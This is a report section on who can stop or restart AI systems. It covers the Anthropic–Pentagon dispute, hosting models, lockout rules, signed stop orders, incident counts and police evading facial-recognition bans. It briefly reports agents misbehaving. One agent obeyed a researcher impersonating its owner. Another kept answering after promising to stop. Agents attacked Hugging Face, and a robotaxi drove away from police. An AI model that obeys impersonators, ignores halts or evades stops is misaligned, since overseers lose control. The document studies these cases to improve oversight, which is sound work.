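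The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government can decide which uses are lawful, and Anthropic can decide whether to sell Claude for them. If they disagree, the contract ends. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's decision to replace Claude, but it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its accounts. Anthropic's right to refuse a sale also does not entitle it to remain a supplier on its own terms.

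Not every capable developer refused the Pentagon in 2026. Michael complained that "the whole industry" had agreed to serve it in the same way "except for one", which is also the best evidence that the Pentagon could manage without that one. If every capable developer had refused, the clash would have been more serious, because the right to decline would have worked as a veto.

The two sides had not agreed on how to end their arrangement. The 2025 agreement could have set a handover period, kept the existing restrictions in force throughout, and named someone to settle urgent exceptions. Analysts in the middle of a war would then have known from the first day how long they could keep using Claude.

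## Who holds the technical means to stop and restart a system

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 in one evening. Customers could not ignore the halt because Anthropic controlled access to the model. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks, even at the height of the contract dispute. The Pentagon controlled its own copy of Claude, so a halt from Anthropic would have worked only if Pentagon staff had carried it out.

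### Four ways to host a model

| Where the model runs | Who can cut access | Who can continue after the developer orders a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Nobody, except by switching to another model |
| The customer's account with a cloud company | The cloud company or the customer | The customer, until the cloud company acts |
| An isolated classified network | The government and its contractors | The government |
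| The customer's own machines, from downloaded weights | Whoever runs the machines | Anyone with a copy |

When a developer serves its own model, the customer's software sends each request to the developer's servers, so the developer can close one customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Staff at such a firm could object or find another model, but they couldn't keep using Claude through a closed account.

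A customer can also stop its own use of a system, though this can be difficult. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. Some now ask for contract terms that let them stop a supplier's AI.

A hospital whose monitor runs on the developer's servers also needs a contract term on continuing the service, because the senior nurse can't override a pause in an emergency if the system is already off. The developer might agree to keep the service on for three more hours at any ward that replies that it is short-staffed.

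When a customer runs a model in a cloud account, the computers belong to a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. A developer that wants to stop one customer from using its model usually has to ask the cloud company to step in or persuade the customer to stop. The cloud company can close the account, but it may know little about what is wrong with the model and even less about the hospital ward using it.

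An AI system is hardest to stop once people have downloaded its weights. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown notices, but these couldn't retrieve the copies people already had. A developer can end a customer's licence, which makes further use unlawful, but the model still runs. If a regulator orders the developer to recall the model, the developer can delete the official download and ask users to stop, but the regulator would have to find the remaining copies itself.

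A local copy lets the ward keep using the system if the developer goes bankrupt, loses its connection or suspends the service by mistake. A hospital that chooses one becomes responsible for stopping it, and should decide in advance who will do so when a warning arrives.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review.

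On 25 September Microsoft announced it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It kept providing other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

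By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands. The Guardian reported that it moved as much as 8,000 terabytes within days of the August article and, citing unnamed sources, that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft had full technical control over its own services but took fifty days to use it, while the unit apparently needed only a few days. Suspending the account in August, while Microsoft investigated, would have meant acting on a newspaper report, and a hospital could not safely keep its records with a cloud company that cut off customers whenever the press accused them. Microsoft could have frozen only the disputed storage, a smaller step to take on early evidence.

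Moving the data was not an override, because Microsoft had not yet ordered a halt. Even after 25 September, Microsoft's decision applied only to its own services. A customer that loses one supplier may generally take lawful work to another. If the surveillance was unlawful, only a court or a government with authority over the unit could have stopped it everywhere.

### Whether Anthropic could switch off the Pentagon's Claude

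The Pentagon's fear of losing Claude during an operation led to unusually detailed evidence about who controls a model on a military network. The government's claim changed during the two lawsuits. It first cited hidden backdoors, in Emil Michael's memo. At a March hearing, its lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates to interfere with military operations. At the May appeal hearing, the government warned of "an operational veto" and of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

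Anthropic answered with a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He wrote that the company had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model during an operation. Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved it, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

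Anthropic had a lawsuit to win when it made these statements, so the government's response is better evidence. In March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government also conceded it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way. The Pentagon ran the networks and had a strong reason to look for a back door, so the fact that it did not produce one is fairly convincing evidence that none existed.

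The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described a monitor inside the government version of Claude. The monitor only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot change what the model does. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates, and did not require it to have a kill switch. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon worried Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations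 and that people might die as a result.

The evidence strongly suggests that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but every developer can train its model to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon tests each new version, which reduces the risk of refusals but can't remove it, since nobody can try every request. It also has the right to reject updates, which protects it from unwelcome changes, but a customer that rejects every update will eventually be using an old model with known faults.

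The same arrangement prevents the developer from stopping a system for safety reasons. If Anthropic discovered that the military's version of Claude was misreading intelligence reports, it could warn the Pentagon but not stop the model. The White House wanted this arrangement, and in June it told agencies to make sure no outsider could disable AI that troops depend on. This is reasonable for a weapon in combat, but the Pentagon then needs someone who receives the developer's warnings at any hour and has the power to act on them.

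### Stopping an agent in several places

An agent is harder to halt than a model that only answers questions, because several organisations run different parts of the agent. Perez concludes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system. None of them can stop the whole system, and nobody has the authority to do so.

An AI model is separate from the program that runs it. When a model is asked to send an email, it only writes a request. The program holds the login for the email account and sends the message. Whoever controls the logins can therefore stop the action, whatever the model writes, by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

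Suppose the hospital has an agent that orders medicines. The developer serves the model, a cloud company runs the program, and the hospital holds the login to the supplier's ordering system. If the developer halts the model, the agent writes no new orders, but the supplier still ships those it has already received. If the hospital has set up another company's model as a backup, the program may switch to it automatically and keep ordering. The hospital would then have overridden the halt without any of its staff deciding to. If the hospital revokes the login instead, the ordering stops, but the agent may go on using other accounts.

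A complete stop may therefore need all three organisations to act. If each has a 90 percent chance of acting within an hour, and they act independently, the chance that all three do is 0.9^3, or about 73 percent. These figures are invented, but any organisation that relies on several others to stop a system will face the same problem, because any one of them could fail to act in time.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Until then, OpenAI had the means to stop the agents but did not know that it needed to, and Hugging Face could only protect its own systems.

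Perez would require organisations to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could do so, and would give public authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure. The duty seems right, because revoking an agent's login can still stop it when the model's developer doesn't respond. The emergency power needs more caution, because a cloud company that shuts down a whole data centre to stop one agent might also take down the ward's monitor. The order should therefore specify the smallest account or machine whose shutdown would stop the agent.

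Separate stops also create a problem at the restart. Suppose the developer and the hospital both halt the medicine agent. The hospital fixes its part and restores the login, but the agent stays off because the developer hasn't turned the model back on. A week later the developer does, and the agent starts ordering medicines when nobody at the hospital expects it.

### Who may switch it back on

American workplace law solved a version of this problem for factory machines. Before repairing a machine, a worker cuts off its power and puts a personal padlock on the switch. Under the lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147(e)(3), only the worker who applied the lock may remove it. If several people work on the machine, each adds a lock, and the machine can't start until every lock is off.

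The employer may have someone else remove the lock only if the worker is unavailable. The procedure for doing so must be documented, covered in training, and as safe as having the worker remove the lock. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility and make all reasonable efforts to contact them. The worker must know that the lock is gone before resuming work there.

If the rule were applied to AI, only the overseer who ordered a halt could lift it. The medicine agent would stay off until the developer and the hospital had both removed their locks. The exception would cover an overseer who has left the company or can't be reached, but not one who refuses to lift the halt. The distinction is useful because an impatient manager may be tempted to treat a refusal as an absence.

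The comparison is weaker because their motives differ. The worker holds the key because the machine could crush their hand, but an AI overseer is seldom in danger and may not be in a hurry to restart the system. A developer that has suspended monitors at a thousand hospitals could take weeks to fix a fault that needs only a day's work, so a lockout rule for AI would need a right of appeal.

Some US brokers let customers send orders straight to a stock exchange under the broker's name. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule (15c3-5) requires these brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a trader who thinks a block is wrong has to persuade the broker to lift it.

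The rule allows one exception, for customers that are themselves registered brokers. If such a customer knows more than the broker about the person behind the trades, the broker may hand over certain regulatory checks to that customer by written contract, after a thorough review. The broker remains responsible for those checks and can't hand over the financial limits.

A developer that serves its own model is in much the same position as the broker. It could keep control of the restart but let the hospital decide what the hospital knows best, such as when enough nurses have arrived to switch the monitor off safely. The comparison doesn't apply to the Pentagon's Claude or to downloaded weights, where the developer has no controls to keep.

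Exclusive control helps only if the company that has it is competent. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and faulted it for lacking procedures to guide staff during such an incident.

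### Holds that run out

A halt can also have a time limit from the start. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes this for automated systems that run a city's buildings, electricity and traffic lights. He uses "override" to mean what this report calls a halt.

People with less authority can pause a system on less evidence, but only for a shorter time. A duty engineer who sees an immediate risk to safety or to the system can pause it for up to four hours. A municipal official can pause it for up to 72 hours if measurements of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed thresholds. A civic board that includes residents can pause it for up to 30 days for serious or lasting harm, and must then require a plan to fix the problem and notify the public.

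During a hold, the machinery keeps running but switches to a simpler mode that engineers have already tested, which serves as the safe state. Traffic lights, for example, go back to fixed timings with time for pedestrians in every cycle.

Mushkani simulated the idea in three settings:

- **Electricity.** A power shortage forced the grid to cut supply to some customers. Under the ordinary controller, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.61 times as large a share of their demand as everyone else. After the switch to the simpler mode the ratio fell to 0.69, so they lost a smaller share than other customers. The total shortfall stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours.
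- **Heating.** A community centre turned its heating down at eight in the evening while older people stayed until ten. Keeping it on removed both uncomfortable hours and used 77 more kilowatt-hours, about 1 percent of the building's total.
- **Traffic.** The median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

Mushkani used synthetic data and had run no field trial. He presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any real city. The results are also weaker evidence for the time limits than they may look. The simulations compare an ordinary controller with a fairer or more cautious one. The ordinary electricity controller was designed to disadvantage the protected customers, so a mode built to share the cuts more evenly was bound to do better. No simulated engineer misjudged a risk or let a hold expire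 too early, so the results can't show whether four hours is a better limit than two or twelve.

Mushkani also doesn't appear to name anyone who must approve the restart. If the ordinary controller comes back automatically after four hours, a pause that began at 2 a.m. ends at 6 a.m., possibly with the fault still present. The duty engineer could ask the municipal official to extend the pause, but this requires someone to be awake.

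A padlocked machine stays off even if everyone forgets about it, but a machine on a timed hold may restart when the time runs out. An automatic restart is tolerable for traffic lights that were paused because they made pedestrians wait too long. An agent that has attacked another company should stay off until someone decides to restart it. The overseer should face the deadline instead, and would have to justify the halt again or hand the decision to someone else.

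### Checking who sent the order

An order to stop or restart a system is only useful if the receiver can tell that it is genuine. The overseer can sign the order digitally with a secret key, and the receiving system can check the signature against the matching public key, which it already holds. If anyone has altered the order, the check fails. A date and a serial number prevent an old order from working twice. The system must also check that the sender is allowed to stop that machine, because a genuine message can still come from someone without the authority.

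The nurse can do something similar by phone. She should call the developer on a number the hospital already has, not one printed in the notice.

The agent that obeyed a stranger in Perez's account had no check of this kind. The case comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), which tested agents on Discord, a chat service. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it for sensitive information, and it refused. He then changed his display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, the agent noticed that his permanent user number didn't match and refused again. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange, so it accepted him as its owner and followed his orders.

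The agent was able to check identity, as it had minutes earlier, but nothing required it to check every time. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's standing instructions, though they warn that this is harder when an agent works across several services. One successful impersonation doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

In one test, an agent promised a researcher that it would stop responding. It announced this more than a dozen times but kept answering whenever someone new spoke to it, because it had no way to mute itself. An agent's promise to stop therefore can't replace cutting off its access.

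The more harm a false order could do, the more carefully staff should check it. If someone forges a stop order to an agent that sorts invoices, the company loses an hour's work, so the agent should stop first and let staff check afterwards. A forged stop order to a system that monitors a hospital ward could leave thirty patients unmonitored, so staff should take two minutes to confirm the order by phone before stopping the system. Staff should always check a restart order before acting on it, because the system is already stopped and someone has judged it dangerous to run.

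An employee with a valid key might restart a model that the company's leadership had paused, because a signature can't show that the sender followed the organisation's own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants the model to behave, addresses a similar case. When the people instructing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making process has the final say by default. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is going around that process, for example by training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive.

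Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. If an employee restarted Claude after a pause without authority, and Claude had strong evidence of this, it should refuse to work. If an employee shut it down without authority, it should let this happen. Treating the two cases differently makes sense for most systems, because the company can reverse a wrongful shutdown more easily than the harm from a wrongful restart. It works less well on the ward, where a wrongful shutdown can also hurt people, so the hospital would need its own check on who can switch the monitor off.

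The constitution is a weak control by itself. Claude may never see evidence that an employee lacks authority, and it may misjudge what it does see, as the agent on Discord did. Training also makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. The same should apply to a restart, so the login should fail for an employee acting alone, however the model judges the request.

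## How often halts are missing, ignored or evaded

Padlocks, signatures and revoked logins help only after somebody has decided to stop a system. In most publicly recorded cases of harm from AI, nothing stopped the system. Much less evidence exists on how often people carry on after a halt, and the most useful comes from airline pilots and American police forces.

### Incidents in which nothing stopped the system

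Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, maintains. It lists harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, from deepfakes to fatal car crashes. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which answered independently. He then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213:

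| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| Somebody could have stopped it, but nobody did | 340 |
| The technology to stop it existed, but the legal authority didn't | 506 |
| The technology to stop it didn't exist | 126 |

The last three rows add up to 972 incidents without a stop, or 80 percent. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but the harm was already over, so Perez counts the incident as one without a stop.

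When an AI system was stopped, it was usually by an institution. Companies and other private bodies accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32.

The 80 percent figure may well overstate how often people fail to stop AI systems, because a system stopped early is less likely to make the news. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and people stop half of them in time. If the press reports 10 percent of the stopped cases and 40 percent of the others, the database will contain 50 incidents with a stop and 200 without one. It will show no stop in 80 percent of incidents, when the true share is 50 percent. Perez acknowledges this bias. Nobody knows what share of all incidents the database captures.

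The split between missing law and missing technology is even less certain. Perez classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he thought the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He also noted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher could reasonably class many of these cases as technical. Moving 190 of the 506 legal gaps to the technical category would leave 316 in each. The legal gaps include 236 informational harms, the type most likely to include deepfakes, so the reclassification needed to remove the legal majority would be large but not absurd.

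For physical harms with no available stop, however, technology was missing in most cases (51 of 64), including 30 of the 35 that involved agents, a category in which Perez includes self-driving cars and robots. A hospital or a company running agents should therefore check that it can stop its systems before it debates who has the authority to do so.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He also rechecked 24 cases where they had agreed, and changed five. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, but the recheck can't show how often because he chose mostly hard cases.

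None of these figures measures overrides. The 340 incidents in the second row come closest, but they mostly concern people who could have ordered or carried out a stop and didn't. Perez recorded whether a stop happened, not whether anyone disobeyed an order to stop. "No stop" could mean that a developer never suspended a faulty monitor, or that the developer suspended it and a hospital ignored the notice. He also looked for systems that resisted a stop themselves and found two, including a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

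### Pilots who land when they should go around

Aviation has much better figures on people who disregard an instruction to stop. An approach to a runway is "unstable" if, below a set height, the aircraft is still too fast, off its flight path, descending too quickly or not ready to land. Airlines generally require pilots on an unstable approach to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

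Pilots rarely abandon an unstable approach, even though the rule requires a go-around. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 percent of those end in a go-around.

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, tried to explain this using an anonymous online survey in which 2,340 pilots from around the world described a recent unstable approach in detail. The 3 percent figure comes from earlier industry data, not the survey. About half of the pilots had both continued an unstable approach and gone around from one within five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one or the other, to avoid just comparing cautious pilots with bold ones.

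Pilots in this half of the sample who described continuing the approach had not felt in much danger. They rated it 2.36 on a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable it was, while those who described going around rated theirs 4.20. Fewer than half of the pilots who described continuing had discussed a go-around with the rest of the crew. When asked what had influenced them, they rated their own experience highest, at 2.68 out of 4. They rated commercial pressure to land at 1.60 and pressure from the company at 1.25.

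These pilots also had little reason to expect trouble, since only 45 percent said their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots in general thought the go-around criteria were unrealistic, though Blajev and Curtis suspect this view is partly a rationalisation.

Some of the difference in perceived risk probably reflected a difference in actual risk. Pilots who described going around were about twice as likely to report a wet or otherwise contaminated runway, or not being able to see enough. Pilots were randomly assigned which kind of approach to describe, but this didn't equalize the weather on those approaches. The approaches had also happened about three years earlier on average, and pilots who landed safely may remember the approach as safer than it was.

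Some of the 97 percent of pilots who broke the rule were right to land. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The rule also misses many dangerous landings, since just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a stable approach. But the pilots who had continued leaned slightly towards agreeing that they shouldn't have, at 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 among those who had gone around.

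A few airlines told the researchers off the record that they tracked go-arounds. Most of these put compliance at 3 to 5 percent, but a couple put it near 100 percent. Nobody has checked those claims independently. If they are right, low compliance isn't inevitable, because airlines flying similar aircraft under similar rules get very different results. Management is a likely reason. Blajev and Curtis concluded that most airline managers were disengaged from the problem, though only 128 managers gave usable answers.

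They recommend that managers follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the pilots, and that airlines give pilots some discretion within set limits. For example, a crew that must normally touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway might agree, in the briefing before the descent, to allow ten seconds if the runway is long and dry. Pilots would then break the rule less often because it would fit the conditions better.

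The 3 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI. An airline's go-around rule covers every flight, and pilots have seen many unstable approaches end well. A developer's suspension notice is rarer and concerns a newly found fault, so staff may take it more seriously. The pilots' reasoning is more likely to apply. Most of those who broke the rule thought they could manage, and were not claiming an emergency. A nurse who has worked with the same monitor for two years may think the same after a suspension notice.

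### Face searches that San Francisco's police borrowed

Some American cities have banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, which uses AI to match a photograph of a face against a database. Each ban halts one use of AI, with the city council as the overseer and the police as the deployer.

San Francisco banned facial recognition in 2019. MacMillan (2024) revealed in the Washington Post that some police officers then asked other agencies to run searches for them. The police department reported five such searches to the city's board of supervisors. Two officers asked a regional intelligence centre to identify suspects in robberies, assaults and stabbings in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match.

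The department's leadership knew about the requests by the time it filed that report, because San Francisco requires its police to disclose each year how they have used surveillance technology. A spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the spokesman wouldn't say whether anyone had been disciplined. The city imposed no penalty on the department. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches, most of them by two officers.

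The true number may be higher. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police also sent flyers with pictures of suspects to other forces, which might then run the pictures through their own software. San Francisco's officers could then get a match without requesting one. The police department called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

In July 2024 Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*, the suit alleges 42 failures to give the notice the ordinance requires. That figure covers all kinds of missing notice, so it is not a count of banned face searches. The group had told the city about the outsourced searches earlier, because the ordinance gives the city thirty days to fix a problem before anyone can sue. It alleges that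 the city never fixed the problem.

Matt Dorsey, a member of the board of supervisors, responded with a bill to change the ordinance. The Voice of San Francisco quotes him calling such lawsuits a "legislate-and-litigate" shakedown, because the people who devised the law stood to gain financially from suing under it. His complaint about who collects the money may be fair, but the city had imposed no consequences of its own, and without lawsuits the police would have had less reason to obey the ordinance.

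The 2020 ban in Austin, Texas, covered "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the searches themselves, so it also applied when another force ran the search. MacMillan found that Austin's police had nonetheless received results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a nearby suburb, and had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches. Some appeared to produce matches, and police later charged at least one of the people identified.

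Austin's city manager could also approve an exception, similar to a waiver, where there was an "imminent threat or danger". A police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had ever authorised the searches. One detective wrote to Leander only that he was trying to identify a suspect and that his robbery unit had recommended the officer there. His colleagues evidently knew about the arrangement, and emailing Leander was easier than asking the city manager for an exception.

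### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022. Agaro (2025), writing for the privacy group EPIC, says the new ordinance limited searches to specific violent crime cases. Other accounts say it also allowed searches for missing persons. The ordinance didn't allow the police to scan everyone who walked past a camera.

Project NOLA, a nonprofit led by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs its own network of more than 5,000 cameras in New Orleans, about 200 of them with facial recognition. When one of these detected a possible match with a wanted person, an app alerted officers on their phones, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025). Lagarde says the police had received alerts since 2022. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests.

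Accounts differ on whether the department's leadership knew about the alerts. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, said that she paused them after discovering that some officers had downloaded the app, according to ALT 92.3, a radio station relaying a television interview. Lagarde said that Kirkpatrick had been "very familiar" with the system, according to a summary of the Washington Post's investigation by the campaign group Know Your Rights Camp. Both have an interest in their version. Kirkpatrick's account implies that individual officers were evading the ordinance without her knowledge, while Lagarde's implies that the department's leadership tolerated it. In either case, enough officers used the alerts for long enough that some supervisors probably knew.

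Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts on 7 April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were legal, according to Government Technology. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes a pause that began in the district that includes the French Quarter and extended across the city a few weeks later. Kirkpatrick told Michigan Public (2025) that she acted before the Post published its story. That is true, but the Post had already been asking questions, and she probably would not have acted that month without them.

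The pause covered only the city's own police. Project NOLA also worked with state troopers, federal agents and sheriffs in nearby parishes, whom Kirkpatrick could not command. In May, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and searchers used Project NOLA's cameras to look for them. The organisation's system found two of the men in the French Quarter, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission. Lagarde cited cases like this to argue that a pause loses time and sometimes lives.

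He may be right about some cases, and a manhunt is a much better reason for an exception than an ordinary robbery inquiry. But the police had been receiving alerts for at least two years, far too long to count as an emergency. If they thought the ordinance was causing deaths, they should have asked the council to change it.

After the pause, Kirkpatrick sought the council's approval for immediate facial recognition alerts. She told a council committee that "everybody has been able to see the benefit" of them, according to Biometric Update. The council considered an ordinance to allow the alerts but put off its decision in September 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Project NOLA, which had frozen the department's access to its cameras, restored ordinary viewing after a meeting in November but kept the facial recognition alerts off.

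Keeping the system off while asking for permission was the right approach, though it came years late. Nobody seems to have faced consequences for the earlier use. In *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), an opinion piece in The Lens, a local campaigner complains that "nobody was held accountable", and there is no published account of a penalty.

### Why it was easy to carry on

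In all three cities, the overseer had no reliable way to tell that police were still using the technology. San Francisco's council learned of the searches from the department itself, and a newspaper made the Austin and New Orleans cases public. A court case may not expose a banned search either. Police treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, so in most places prosecutors don't have to tell the defendant about it.

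Milwaukee's police had also been asking other forces to run face searches for them, though the city had no ban on the technology. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, quotes the acting chair of the city's Fire and Police Commission, who learned at a public meeting that the searches were still going on and said, "My trust is diminished." The next day, the police announced a moratorium on "any and all" use. That wording should cover searches run by other forces, but the commission will find out about a breach only if it can inspect officers' requests for them.

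Audits can help if they happen often enough. In May 2026, San Francisco's police audited the use of their licence plate database. They found that the same regional centre that had received requests for face searches had made 299 searches on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies, according to Zhou (2026), in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*. The police cut off the centre's access, but the searches had already gone on for about a year.

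Detection doesn't achieve much by itself. Aircraft record flight data, so an airline can identify almost every unstable landing. Yet most airlines that tracked compliance found that pilots nearly always landed anyway. Unless a manager asks the crew what happened, pilots learn that the rule doesn't matter.

Having another way to do the job also helps staff comply with a halt. San Francisco and Austin barred their detectives from using facial recognition, but the detectives still had suspects to identify, and a neighbouring force had the tool. At the Pentagon, Claude reportedly remained in use after the department's August target because it was hard to replace. But a substitute isn't always enough. Pilots can safely go around instead of completing almost any unstable landing, and are approved to do so, but they seldom do, perhaps because it is more trouble than landing.

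Deadlines probably matter less than one might expect. Pilots on an unstable approach have only about a minute to decide, yet they gave commercial pressure a low score. Microsoft may have been in a hurry when it tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, but nobody has documented why it went ahead. Some of the police cases, such as the jail escape, were urgent, but others were routine inquiries in which a detective could have waited a day for the city manager's answer.

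All of these cases came to light because somebody noticed a breach, so they can't show how common breaches are. The five known banned searches in San Francisco might be nearly all that took place or a small fraction. Nobody appears to have counted overrides of AI halts in any industry. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need a list of halts that includes the ones everybody obeyed, which rarely make the news.

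It is even harder to tell how many overrides were justified. The dozens of arrests in New Orleans may overstate the benefit of the alerts, because police might have made some of them anyway through the searches that the ordinance allowed. A fair comparison would subtract those arrests and also count the people officers stopped because the system misidentified them.
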